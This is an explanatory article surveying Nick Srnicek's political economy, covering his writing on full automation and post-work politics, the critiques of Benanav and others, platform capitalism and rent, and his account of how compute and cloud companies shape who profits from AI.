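# Nick Srnicek on automation, platform capitalism and the political economy of AI

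## The case for full automation and its critics

Nick Srnicek (born 1982) is a Canadian political economist who writes about digital technology from the political left. He completed a doctorate in international relations at the London School of Economics in 2013, taught at several London universities and moved to King's College London in 2017, where he is now Senior Lecturer in Digital Economy. His King's College London staff profile, *Nick Srnicek*, lists four main books: two about work and how to reduce it, one about digital platforms and one about AI.

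All of them concern who owns a technology and who receives the income from it. Two terms recur in his answers, rent and compute. Rent is income from controlling access to something scarce, rather than from producing something. Compute is the computing power, in the form of specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. His early work deals less with either than with the simpler question of why people do not work less if machines can do more and more of the work.

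### The manifesto

Srnicek's first widely read answer came in May 2013, when he and the political theorist Alex Williams released *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. Cunningham, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces the term "accelerationism" to a 2010 book by Benjamin Noys, who meant it as a criticism. Srnicek and Williams rejected the philosopher Nick Land's belief that the speed of capitalism alone would bring about a technological singularity and leave behind human beings, who only slowed it down. They argued that capitalism moves fast but always within the same limits, producing patent wars and slightly better gadgets but not the three-hour working day that John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930.

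They proposed to keep the technology and change its purpose. They called the existing systems of production, finance and logistics "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism", and argued that a left that dreamed of smashing them, or of retreating to small communities, would lose. They denied being techno-utopians, because they saw technology as necessary but never sufficient without political action. The manifesto contains no policy that a government could enact. Its three medium-term goals are a network of left-wing intellectual institutions, media reform and a rebuilding of class power. In "On Cunning Automata" (2014), the pair wrote about high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and firms compete on speed.

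### *Inventing the Future*

Srnicek and Williams set out their policies a year later in *Inventing the Future* (2015), by which time they had dropped the accelerationist label. Srnicek later pointed out that one of these policies, a shorter working week, is a demand for life to slow down. The book begins by criticising their own side. They argue that large movements, from the anti-globalisation protests of the late 1990s to Occupy Wall Street, rose quickly, won little and faded. They grant that state repression explains some of this, but blame the rest on "folk politics", a habit of trusting whatever is immediate: spontaneous action over long campaigns, local groups over large institutions, and strong feeling over analysis of how the economy works. For example, residents might save one hospital from closure while the government carries on privatising the rest of the health service.

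Srnicek and Williams accept that all politics starts locally and that local methods suit a campaign against an eviction. But they think these methods are inadequate for replacing capitalism, because it operates on a scale too large for an assembly in a city square to affect.

In *(Why We Can't) Let the Machines Do It*, Lewis and Bell (2015) responded by raising the case of Indigenous movements, which defend particular places and are often well aware of how global power works. They asked whether these movements must sign up to a universal programme now in return for a promise of autonomy after capitalism. They also objected that the book's complaints about online outrage name no incidents, which makes it easier to dismiss anger about abuse inside left-wing groups. This second criticism seems right, because the book gives a detailed example of emotion crowding out thought, the 1985 Live Aid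 famine appeal, but nothing comparable for social media. On the first, Srnicek and Williams sort movements by whether they aim at something local or at capitalism itself, but a community fighting a mining company may well be doing both.

Srnicek and Williams base the economic half of the book on the claim that capitalism now needs too few workers for the number of people who depend on a wage. They call the remainder a surplus population and give it several causes. When China, India and the former communist countries entered the world economy, 1.5 billion more people came to rely on wages. Racism and sexism shut others out of jobs, and technology reduces the labour needed for each unit of output.

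Srnicek and Williams were more careful about technology than their slogan suggests. They acknowledged that machines had been eliminating jobs for two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, since cheaper goods sell in larger quantities and new industries hire. When cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each American bank branch, for example, banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers held steady. They argued that this pattern would break if demand did not grow enough when prices fell, if required skills changed faster than people could learn them, or if a labour-saving technology were so general that new industries adopted it from the start and never hired many people. They thought several of these conditions already held, and cited estimates that machines could take over between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs within two decades.

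In *The future of labour in digital capitalism*, Carrigan (2016) quotes the book's predictions, including more insecure work, longer "jobless recoveries" after recessions, growing slums and universities reduced to job training. The book relied on projections that US unemployment would stay above its pre-2008 level until 2024, but unemployment had fallen below that level by 2018.

Four demands follow from this diagnosis. The best known is full automation, meaning that machines should take over as much necessary work as possible so that people can work less. The others are a shorter working week with no cut in pay, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Together they form a "post-work" politics, in which people no longer need a job to have a decent income and work is no longer the centre of life.

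Each demand needs the others. Automation alone would leave people with no wage and nothing in its place, which the economist Joan Robinson called the misery of not being exploited at all. A basic income, which the state pays to everyone without conditions, removes that threat. It also lets people turn down bad jobs, so employers have to offer more. More expensive labour gives firms a reason to buy machines, and Srnicek and Williams thought cheap labour was a large part of why firms had not bought them already. Fewer than one in ten of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed any. A shorter working week shares out the remaining hours and keeps labour scarce enough to stop wages falling. The demands also include weakening the work ethic, because a government that paid people without jobs would not last long while most voters believed that income must be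 earned through work.

A demand made on its own can be turned against its purpose. Srnicek (2018), in *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, observed that right-wing supporters of basic income want it to replace the welfare state. Lewis and Bell, who endorsed all four demands, agreed that pressing them together makes them harder to co-opt, but still saw a real risk of it. Srnicek and Williams called the demands "non-reformist reforms", changes that push the limits of what capitalism can concede and leave the left stronger for the next fight, and they expected the work to take decades. Their model was the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market thinkers founded in 1947. *PostCapitalism*, Owen Hatherley's review of the book in the London Review of Books, noted how much it emphasises think tanks that had their answers ready when Keynesian economics faltered in the 1970s.

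Srnicek and Williams raised an obvious objection to their own argument. If robots were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been rising quickly, yet productivity growth had slowed around the world. They replied that low wages were holding back investment and that digital technology takes five to fifteen years to show up in the figures. They then shifted to arguing that people should bring about full automation, whether or not it was already happening. This defends their demand for full automation but doesn't support the claim that automation explains the shortage of jobs.

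### Benanav's objection

The economic historian Aaron Benanav challenged that claim in two 2019 essays for *New Left Review* and then in a book, *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He counts Srnicek and Williams among the "automation theorists" and agrees with them that there are too few decent jobs for the people who need them. But he attributes the shortage to slower output growth rather than faster productivity growth.

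His explanation starts with manufacturing. After the Second World War, one country after another built up export industries, until by the 1970s world markets were crowded and factories had more capacity than they could profitably use. Firms responded by investing less. World manufacturing output grew by about 7 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but by less than 2 per cent a year in the years after the 2008 crisis. No other sector replaced manufacturing as the main source of growth. Workers moved into services, where productivity rises slowly and employers often compete by keeping pay down. Most people cannot afford to stay unemployed for long, so they end up underemployed in insecure, part-time and badly paid work.

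A rule of arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Employment growth is roughly output growth minus productivity growth. The figures below are invented.

| Invented case | Output growth | Productivity growth | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 3% | +1% |
| Automation speeds up | 4% | 6% | −2% |
| The economy stagnates | 1% | 2% | −1% |

Jobs disappear in both of the lower rows, so someone looking for work could not tell the two economies apart without checking productivity growth, which doubles in one and falls in the other. The slowdown that Srnicek and Williams conceded in 2015 fits stagnation. But the arithmetic does not establish causation. The automation row holds output growth at 4 per cent, although faster productivity growth would normally cut prices and raise sales, as it did when banks installed cash machines. The predictions that Carrigan copied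 out also already included slow growth, as a reason why replacement jobs would not appear. The two sides therefore disagree about which cause matters more, and Benanav has the stronger case for the decades before 2020.

If Benanav is right, much of the 2015 programme survives, including the shorter working week. If productivity in the stagnant economy means output per hour, total hours fall by 1 per cent a year, and everyone could keep a job if each person worked 1 per cent less each year. That would take about 24 minutes off a 40-hour week in the first year and reduce it to roughly 36 hours after ten. Output would still grow by 1 per cent a year, so nobody would need to take a pay cut. The argument against the work ethic also survives, since it never depended on automation. Basic income becomes harder to fund, because the total it comes out of grows by 1 per cent a year instead of 4, which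 means taking more from people who already have money. Benanav also doubts that a basic income would address the underlying problem, which is that private owners decide whether to invest.

Full automation fares worst, because the left can still hold it as a goal but can no longer present it as a trend that is already under way and only needs directing. Benanav's own alternative doesn't require full automation, since people could use existing technology to share out the necessary work and guarantee one another the basics.

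Generative AI has reopened the argument about growth. Jacobin's *The AI Revolution Could Usher In a New Age of Stagnation* (2026) argues that critics have mostly asked what happens if the several-hundred-billion-dollar bet on AI fails, and considers what happens if it pays off. Stagnation and automation would then no longer be rival explanations, because an economy could have both if machines replaced workers faster than anyone found new things to sell.

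### Housework

These arguments about automation concern paid jobs. In 2015, Lewis and Bell complained that Srnicek and Williams prioritised ending mostly white, male work and left care and domestic labour until later. They also found a footnote in *Inventing the Future* where Srnicek and Williams admitted that household technology had tended to raise the demands of housework without freeing any time. In their reply, *Reinventing the Future* (2015), published on The Disorder of Things, Srnicek and Williams accepted that critics had raised fundamental questions about what a post-work world would involve.

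*After Work* (2023), which Srnicek wrote with the feminist theorist Helen Hester, expands that footnote into a book. It starts from the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that running water, gas and electrical appliances transformed the American home without saving housewives much time. The sociologist Joann Vanek had reported in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

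Household appliances did not reduce the hours spent on housework, partly because standards rose. A family with a washing machine changes its clothes more often. Appliances also brought work that laundresses and commercial laundries used to do back into the house, where one person did it. And each household went on doing everything separately, with its own machine, kitchen and cook. As in the labour market, higher productivity was offset by more work, in this case more washing.

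This is awkward for the case for full automation, because a labour-saving machine then saves labour only if people also settle how much is enough and who does the rest. Hester and Srnicek's proposals therefore have little to do with robots. They want communal care, so that looking after children and the old does not fall on isolated families. They also want people to have control over their own time, and they want "public luxury", meaning good shared facilities in place of a private copy of everything. Here they look back to experiments such as the municipal housing of 1920s Vienna, with its common laundries and kindergartens. The podcast notes in Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work* describe the book as an argument for transforming work and care, "not just adding gadgets". The concession makes it a better book but a less exciting programme, since shared laundries and kitchens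 require people to give up some privacy and convenience.

Paul Mason and Aaron Bastani put more faith in the technology than Srnicek and Williams do. In *PostCapitalism* (2015), Mason argues that digital goods are already undermining prices and profits because they cost almost nothing to copy. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Bastani expects cheap solar power, automation and asteroid mining to bring general abundance. Benanav's objection applies more strongly to both of them than to Srnicek and Williams, who could fall back on treating automation as a demand.

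### The dispute in 2026

The fear of a jobless future has since moved from left-wing publishers to San Francisco, where people talk about a "permanent underclass". Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes the worry that AI will lock in a stratified economic order, and that anyone who has not made money by then never will.

Srnicek thinks it is a mistake, though an understandable one, to expect AI to transform all office work as quickly as it has changed programming. In a 2026 interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, he said that programmers had seen their whole way of working change within months and were extrapolating to every other office job. He expects AI to spread, and the economy to change, more slowly than that, but he did not explain why. He also thinks that while others ask how to escape the underclass, the left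 should be asking how to stop one from forming. His answer still resembles the 2015 proposal for less work and a guaranteed livelihood, but it now starts in the workplace. He pointed to reports that Meta was recording its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements, which is the kind of data a company needs to train an AI agent to do their jobs, and he predicted that fights over such monitoring would soon become prominent.

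Williams has moved further from the old slogan. In 2013 he and Srnicek wanted to take over capitalism's machines and redirect them, but he now puts control before acceleration. Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, asked him whether generative AI was the perfect match for a book that called for accelerating automation "enthusiastically". Williams answered that the left's version would require public control of the technology, probably through the state or a supranational body, and that any left-wing view of AI had to start by recognising the industry as primarily a financial enterprise.

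Parties have shown little interest in either. Kayser-Bril found that Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 to turn digital productivity gains into shorter hours but had dropped the promise by 2025. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a four-day week funded by a tax on robots. Kayser-Bril also thought that generative AI could not replace people on any meaningful scale, a view that quickly became outdated, at least for software.

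Layoff counts are not enough to establish how fast AI is displacing people. Companies choose what to blame for a layoff, and AI may sound better to investors than falling sales. The counts can also be too low, because they leave out firms that stop hiring junior staff. They would also miss the change Srnicek expects soonest, in which employers keep people on for the time being while recording how they do their jobs.

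## Platform capitalism: data, network effects and monopoly

In his next book, *Platform Capitalism* (2017), Srnicek turned from workers to the companies that own the technology. He treats Google, Amazon and Uber as ordinary capitalist firms that need profits to fend off competitors, and sets aside their founders' ideals.

Srnicek begins with the glut of manufacturing capacity that Benanav later cited against the automation theorists. As profits in industry fell, investors looked for returns elsewhere. In the late 1990s they put more than $256 billion into over 50,000 internet companies, many of which had no source of revenue. The boom ended in 2000, but it left behind millions of miles of cable and the idea that an internet company should grow first and make money later.

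The 2008 financial crisis led to another surge of investment in technology. By 2016 central banks had cut interest rates 637 times and bought more than $12.3 trillion of bonds and other assets. Safe investments paid very little, so hedge funds and mutual funds bought stakes in unproven start-ups. The big technology companies had also piled up cash, much of it in tax havens, and some invested it in younger firms. Meanwhile US unemployment had doubled to 10 per cent, which left many people willing to take insecure work through an app.

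### How a platform works

Cheap money explains only why investors took risks, so Srnicek turns to data to explain why platforms benefited so much from them. He defines a platform as digital infrastructure that enables two or more groups to interact, as Uber does for drivers and passengers. Its owner sits between the groups and also provides the place where they meet, so it can record what they do there. A traditional manufacturer, by contrast, rarely learned what customers did with its product. Srnicek calls data a raw material, which firms extract and refine to target advertising, direct workers or improve their software.

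Platforms tend towards monopoly because of network effects, which make a service more useful to each user as more people join. A network of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, while a rival with 10 people has only 45, about a hundredth as many. The difference in usefulness is smaller than that because most people only want to reach people they know, but those people are probably on the bigger network. Google's search engine benefits in a similar way, since more searches give Google more data to improve its results, and better results attract more searches.

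Platform owners can add to this advantage through cross-subsidy, giving one service away and making up the loss on another, as Google does with email and advertising. They also set the rules on their platforms. Srnicek points out that Uber, which presents itself as a neutral marketplace, raised fares ahead of predicted demand and showed passengers phantom cars to make supply look greater.

He sorts platforms into five types.

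| Type | How the owner makes money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Analyses users' activity and sells targeted space to advertisers | Facebook |
| Cloud | Rents out computing hardware and software | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Industrial | Supplies the systems that connect machines in factories | Siemens |
| Product | Keeps ownership of a good and charges for its use | Rolls-Royce, which bills airlines for each hour they run its jet engines |
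| Lean | Owns the software but few other assets, and takes a cut of each transaction | Uber |

Google at first used search records only to improve its search engine, which brought in no money. When the dot-com crash made investors cautious, Google needed revenue, but charging for searches might have driven users away. It launched AdWords in October 2000 and came to use search records to auction targeted space to advertisers. By early 2016 advertising supplied 89 per cent of its revenue. As people moved from desktop computers to phones, Apple could have come between Google and its users, so Google licensed its Android operating system to phone makers for free. Android ended up on more than 80 per cent of smartphones, which protected Google's search business and gave it a new source of data.

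Srnicek expected other large platforms to behave the same way. They would gather more kinds of data, occupy positions that other firms had to pass through, move into one another's markets and make it hard for users to leave. He made an exception for lean platforms, which he didn't expect to last.

### How the forecasts have fared

Srnicek was most wrong about the lean platforms, which he thought depended on investors' money and low pay. He wrote that they "seem likely to fall apart in the coming years". Some did, such as the grocery delivery company Getir, which pulled out of Europe and the United States in 2024. But Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, just as the cheap money that had supposedly sustained it ran out. US interest rates had by then risen from near zero to above 5 per cent. Uber's operating profit exceeded $5 billion in 2025.

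Srnicek's theory of network effects explains this better than his forecast did. He mentioned that investors hoped the taxi business would become profitable once Uber had a monopoly. Uber never gained a worldwide monopoly, but it sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018, and concentrated on places where it had few serious rivals. It also raised fares and kept treating most of its drivers as contractors, which by Srnicek's figures saves American platforms about 30 per cent of their labour costs.

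He also thought that advertising income was fragile. In an interview with Haberkorn, *Bigger Than the USSR* (2019), he argued that businesses cut advertising early in a recession, and that platforms were running out of newspaper and television advertising to take over. Google and Facebook were already getting 80 to 90 per cent of new spending on digital advertising, so he reasoned that they could only grow by taking business from each other. Yet Google's advertising revenue rose from $79 billion in 2016 to more than $290 billion in 2025, and Facebook's (now Meta's) from $27 billion to more than $190 billion. Srnicek had treated total advertising spending as more or less fixed, but online advertising was also attracting small businesses that had never bought space in a newspaper.

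Srnicek was right that advertising income was exposed to shocks. Quarterly revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell year on year for the first time in spring 2020, and Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time in 2022. Meta partly blamed Apple, which had started asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them. Meta estimated that this would cost it $10 billion that year. Apple's change illustrates the power Srnicek attributes to a firm that controls a position other firms depend on.

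The large platforms have converged in some markets, but they have done better at entering one another's secondary businesses than at displacing one another from their main ones. Amazon now earns more than $65 billion a year from advertising, and Google and Microsoft compete with AWS in cloud computing. But Google closed its social network, Google+, in 2019, and Amazon gave up on its phone. General Electric expected revenue from its factory platform, Predix, to triple by 2020, but was scaling back its software business by 2018.

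The record on closed ecosystems is also mixed. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The court later ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, which makes sense if data is as large a barrier to entry as Srnicek says. But in November 2025 another judge found that regulators had not shown Meta to be a monopoly, because people now spend so much time on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok is a hard case for the theory because it mostly shows people videos by strangers. New users don't need friends there, so Facebook got little protection from already having their friends on its network.

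### The phrase and its critics

The German blogger Sascha Lobo was using the phrase "platform capitalism" in 2014, though reference works often credit Srnicek with coining it. In an essay for the Institute of Network Cultures, Sebastian Olma quotes Lobo's argument that the so-called sharing economy was only one part of this larger development. Lobo worried most that platforms can push down pay by turning any job into an auction. Langley and Leyshon (2016) also developed their own account, in *Platform capitalism*, before Srnicek's book came out. Srnicek added the economic history and the five types of platform.

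Srnicek's version of platform capitalism became influential. Nick Dyer-Witheford, in the P2P Foundation's *Nick Srnicek's Model of Platform Capitalism*, calls it crucial for understanding the big technology companies. Lise Butler, introducing an interview with Srnicek, wrote that his books had influenced the Labour leadership, then under Jeremy Corbyn.

Van Doorn (2018), in *The Parameters of Platform Capitalism*, objects that Srnicek concentrates on competition between firms and gives governments little to do beyond setting monetary policy. Miconi (2022), in *On Value and Labour in the Age of Platforms*, complains that writers use the word "platform" too broadly, applying it to companies as different as Apple and WhatsApp, or Facebook and Uber. Srnicek does leave out Apple because it mainly sells devices, but he includes Rolls-Royce, which is a stranger choice. Although Rolls-Royce collects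 data from its engines and charges by the hour, it is hard to say which groups of users it brings together.

### Rent and unpaid labour

If data is a raw material, its value needs explaining. Srnicek (2021), in *Value, rent and platform capitalism*, challenges the view, common among Marxists, that users create this value through unpaid labour. He considers Christian Fuchs's version the most developed. Fuchs argues that Facebook users produce data that the company sells to advertisers, and he estimated their unpaid work at 64 billion hours for 2011.

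Srnicek's main objection, set out in an essay that also appeared in Portuguese as *Valor, renda e capitalismo de plataforma*, is based on what Marxists mean by value. Surplus value is what workers produce beyond the value of their wages, and competition determines how much their time counts. A baker who takes twice as long as other bakers to make a loaf can't charge twice as much for it. Someone scrolling slowly through Facebook faces no such pressure. If the company managed its users like factory workers, their behaviour would stop revealing what they wanted, and the data would be useless. Srnicek also notes that Facebook and Google generally don't sell personal data, but use it to sell advertisers access to the people they want to reach.

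His other argument is weaker. He says that if capitalism had really gained billions of unpaid workers, it should be booming, but it is sluggish. He concedes in a footnote that a critic could reply that growth would have been even worse without them.

If users don't create the value, platforms must be getting it from somewhere else. Srnicek's answer is that much of their income is rent, paid out of value that other businesses produce. He distinguishes three kinds:

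- Intellectual property rent comes from the legal right to exclude others from an idea. Google paid more than $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2011, largely to get its 17,000 patents.
- Advertising rent comes from controlling personal data and the advertising space that the data makes valuable.
- Infrastructure rent comes from charging for access to a platform that others rely on. In 2017 AWS earned more than all of Amazon's operating income, because the rest of the company was losing money.

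Uber and Airbnb also collect infrastructure rent, although in 2021 Srnicek still expected low margins to be a problem for them. In *The Internet of Landlords*, which Srnicek draws on, Sadowski makes a similar case about companies that rent out as a service what people used to buy.

It is hard to say how much of a platform's income is rent. Suppose a cloud company spends $70 to provide a service and charges $100 for it. If open competition would bring the price down to $77, then $23 of the charge comes from control of a scarce asset and $7 is ordinary profit. But nobody can observe that competitive price. The geographer Brett Christophers deals with this by counting income as rent only where competition is limited. Srnicek rejects that condition and says competition affects how much rent there is, but not whether it exists. On his definition a car hire firm collects rent too, so calling AWS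 a rentier doesn't by itself show that it charges too much. Srnicek also accepts that writing software can create value and that cloud services can make their customers more productive.

If Srnicek is right, campaigns to pay people for using Facebook are misdirected, and the important conflict is between platform owners and the businesses that depend on them. Platforms would also slow growth, since they take a share of the surplus without adding much to it.

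### Surveillance and feudalism

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff instead sees the harm as a threat to people's ability to decide things for themselves. Zuboff argues that companies take more data about people than they need to run a service, use it to predict what those people will do, and sell the predictions. They end up influencing people's behaviour because that is the surest way to make the predictions come true.

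Srnicek and Zuboff agree that collecting data is essential to the advertising business. *Platform Capitalism* borrows Zuboff's line that asking these firms for privacy is like asking Henry Ford to build each Model T by hand. But Srnicek attributes the harm to who owns the platforms and to the competition that drives them to collect more. He argues that Zuboff's focus on advertising and personal data misses much of the digital economy. AWS, for example, can have great power over its customers without predicting what anyone will buy. But a publicly owned Facebook could still manipulate its users, a risk that Zuboff's theory addresses better than Srnicek's.

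Others think platforms have moved the economy beyond capitalism. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that rent has displaced profit and platforms have displaced markets. The best evidence for this is the position of a small manufacturer selling through Amazon. In a market, the manufacturer could win customers with a better or cheaper product, but on Amazon one company decides which products each customer sees, takes a cut of every sale and can change the terms at will, as a lord could on his own land. The French economist Cédric Durand argues in *Technoféodalisme* (2020) that the dominant firms now invest more to capture value from others than to produce it, and that users can't easily leave.

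Evgeny Morozov's "Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason" (2022) replied to earlier versions of this argument, before Varoufakis's book appeared. Morozov objects that capitalists have always used political power and outright seizure alongside ordinary competition, so their use today doesn't show that capitalism is over. Google also spends enormous sums on research and equipment to produce search results, whereas a feudal lord could live off his land without improving it.

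Srnicek's position falls between those of Varoufakis and Morozov. He shares Varoufakis's view that much of the income is rent, but describes platforms and other firms as struggling over how to divide surplus value within capitalism. He also raises Morozov's point about investment as a puzzle for his own theory. After 2008 the American technology giants were among the biggest spenders on equipment and research, while much of the rest of business held back, which is the opposite of how rentiers are supposed to behave. Srnicek suggests that these firms may have taken over much of capitalism's investing, or that rentiers can help steer resources to where they earn the most, but he doesn't choose between the two explanations. Overall, the case for calling this feudalism is weak. The term describes the dependence of Amazon's sellers well, but Amazon itself still has to compete with Google and Microsoft.

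### Public ownership and cooperatives

Srnicek argued for public ownership of the largest platforms in a 2017 Guardian article, *We need to nationalise Google, Facebook and Amazon. Here's why*. He began with Ello, a social network that promised in 2014 never to carry advertising or sell its users' data. Ello attracted a lot of attention but too few members to draw people away from Facebook. If competitors with better practices can't establish themselves, he argued, governments should treat the platforms as they have treated railways and utilities, which also served the public and became cheaper to run as they grew. He thought AI made this urgent because more data would improve the platforms' services, which would attract more users and produce still more data.

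In *The only way to rein in big tech*, Srnicek (2019) suggests that competition may be the problem, because the pursuit of profit causes many of big tech's harms. Regulators usually prefer to encourage competition, but if a government split Facebook into three companies funded by advertising, each would have a reason to collect more data than the other two. Srnicek looks to unions and public ownership instead.

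He was less sure how public ownership would work. He told Haberkorn that earlier nationalisations had each involved one industry in one country, whereas Amazon spans retail, logistics, cloud computing and groceries, and Google can serve a country without having premises there. He admitted that it was "not entirely clear" what nationalising Google or Facebook would mean, which leaves a large gap in a proposal he had made firmly two years earlier.

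Governments could also build new public platforms and leave the existing companies privately owned. *Platform Capitalism* ends by proposing that states fund such platforms as utilities and keep them out of reach of the security services. The Next System Project argues that a commercial platform can't put public debate ahead of profit. It also warns that British and American intelligence agencies already have access to Facebook's and Google's data, and that a state that owned the platforms would get such access even more easily.

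Platform cooperatives, which their workers or users own, avoid that danger. Srnicek doubts that they can compete, since the established companies have the users, the data and enough money to undercut a newcomer. His example is Ride Austin, a non-profit taxi app in Austin, Texas. It grew after Uber and Lyft left the city over a dispute about local regulations, but lost about 70 per cent of its rides when they came back. It closed in 2020.

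Before Srnicek's book appeared, Trebor Scholz made the case for cooperatives in *platform cooperativism vs the sharing economy* (Public Seminar, 2015). Scholz accepted that Uber had money and brand recognition, but thought that independent developers could copy its software and that it might lose its lead, as Myspace and Friendster had. He also pointed to a coalition of 24 worker cooperatives in New York, where workers' pay rose from $10 to $25 an hour after they joined. This is evidence that cooperatives can pay well, but because these were not platforms on Uber's scale, it is not evidence that cooperatives can overcome network effects.

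A defender of cooperatives could add that network effects in taxis are mostly local. A passenger in Austin gains almost nothing from Uber's drivers in Paris, so a cooperative only has to sign up enough drivers in one city. Srnicek partly accepts this. He agreed with Haberkorn that platforms in a single industry are easier to replace than Google or Amazon, but he thinks governments may have to keep the big companies out first. Ethiopia banned foreign taxi apps, and local companies then built services that suited a country with slow internet and few smartphones.

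## Who profits from AI: computing power, data and the cloud

When Srnicek called for Google, Facebook and Amazon to be nationalised in 2017, he expected AI to strengthen them because their users supplied the data it needed. In 2018 he contributed a chapter, "Platform Monopolies and the Political Economy of AI", to *Economics for the Many*, a collection edited by John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor. Two years later he argued that data was probably not the main reason a few firms might come to control AI.

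### From data to compute

He made this argument in *Data, Compute, Labour* (2020), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Economists were then debating how much an early lead in data mattered. Sceptics pointed out that a model with 95 per cent accuracy is seldom worth much more than one with 94 per cent. Others, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, expected the kind of self-reinforcing lead Srnicek had described in 2017. Srnicek thought both sides had neglected two older advantages, equipment and skilled workers.

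He cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used to train the largest models had risen 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Another estimate put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, at $35 million.

AI developers learn what works largely by experiment, so a company with more computing power can try more versions of a model and release a good one sooner. It can also retrain the model more often as the world changes and the old version becomes less accurate. Its researchers can test ideas that smaller firms may not be able to afford for another decade. Better models attract users, and high salaries and access to the equipment attract researchers, who are scarce. DeepMind spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. The extra users and better research bring in money for still more computing power.

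Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $73.5 billion on capital equipment in 2019. By 2026 Google alone was heading towards $175 billion to $185 billion a year (The Next Web, *The AI bubble didn't pop. It sent the bill*), about two and a half times the three companies' 2019 total. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) describes the boom as a build-up of data centres, power supplies and chips as well as software. More than two years before ChatGPT appeared, Srnicek had recognised how much equipment would matter.

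Srnicek's argument also led him to oppose opening up data as a government policy. The European Commission had suggested making companies share data in some circumstances, but he called opening up data "an ineffective idea at best and a counter-productive idea at worst". If a government published a large collection of data, Amazon could use it for free and would also gain customers, because most smaller firms would have to rent its servers to train anything on the data. This is a good argument against relying on open data alone, but a small firm that can afford to rent servers may still be better off with the data than without it.

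Srnicek was also wary of open-source software, which anyone can use and change. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building AI models. Students who learned to use it became easier for Google to recruit, and outside developers improved it, often without pay. He concluded that open source was a strategic tool for the largest firms and not a real alternative to them. But many researchers later moved to PyTorch, a rival from Facebook, so giving away TensorFlow did not tie them to Google for long.

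A new AI company can rent computing power if investors will pay for it, whereas a new social network could not buy the network effects that protected Facebook. High costs still keep out companies without rich backers, and the well-funded newcomers that do get in pay rent to the cloud companies.

### The AI stack

In *Silicon Empires*, his book on the AI industry, Srnicek (2026) divides generative AI into four layers, which together form the AI stack. Each layer depends on the ones below it.

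| Layer | What it supplies | Who leads, by the book's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products such as ChatGPT | No settled leader |
| Models | Trained AI systems that others can build on | 96 organisations released 182 models in 2023 |
| Infrastructure | Data centres, which most firms rent through the cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 64 per cent of the world cloud market |
| Hardware | Specialised chips | Nvidia, with 92 per cent of the market |

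Competition is weakest at the bottom, where profits have also been clearest. Srnicek calls Nvidia the biggest winner of the boom so far. The cloud market share, however, covers all cloud computing, including work unrelated to AI. Nvidia's share of the chips used for training may also be lower than it looks, because Google doesn't disclose how many of its own chips it uses.

The large cloud companies are not used to depending on a supplier that can dictate prices to them. To escape this dependence, they are designing their own chips, as Google has done for about a decade. Microsoft, Google and Meta also support an open-source alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI developers rely on. The cloud companies also face smaller competitors that specialise in AI, some of which used to mine Bitcoin. These competitors have found customers because demand for compute exceeds supply, so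 much so that Microsoft has had to ration it among its own staff. Srnicek is unsure whether the smaller companies would survive the end of the shortage.

### Four ways to make money

AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, so it can be useful in almost every industry. Such technologies usually make money late, once companies have turned them into products for particular industries. Wray (2026), reviewing the book for Jacobin in *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, explains that governments could pay for early work on the internet and semiconductors because they did not need to make a profit. The companies developing AI do need to make a profit, and Srnicek identifies four strategies they use, with most companies following more than one.

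Amazon is his main example of the infrastructure strategy, which Microsoft also follows. They rent computing power to other companies, so they can earn money whichever model or application succeeds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap chatbot because cheaper AI could bring in more cloud customers. Microsoft has also invested in the products of Paige, a healthcare AI company, while bringing them onto its cloud. The strategy's weakness is that companies have to build data centres before they know how much customers will use them. Wray cites the economist Michael Roberts, who argues that many businesses survive only on cheap credit and can't afford to invest heavily in AI.

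OpenAI and Anthropic follow the frontier strategy. They develop the most capable general models and charge people and businesses to use them. Srnicek interprets the pursuit of AGI in commercial terms too. If a model worked well in every sector, its owner would not need to build a separate product for each one. But staying ahead requires enormous amounts of compute, and work on products can take staff and equipment away from research.

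Google follows the conglomerate strategy, aiming to own AI products for many industries, along with the models, data centres and chips behind them. Its healthcare tools, for example, range from personal health to drug development. Google can design these layers to work together and avoid paying another company's profit margin at each one. But it also has to be good at many things at once, and a hospital or bank may prefer a specialist.

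Meta is the book's example of the open strategy. It published the trained parameters of its Llama models, though not the data behind them, so that outside developers could adapt the models and Meta could use their improvements in its own products. Srnicek had earlier written about this strategy for software tools, using TensorFlow, and the book extends his argument to the models themselves. Meta can save money on research this way, but it gives away the kind of model that OpenAI sells, and a business that runs Llama on Amazon's servers pays Amazon to use those servers.

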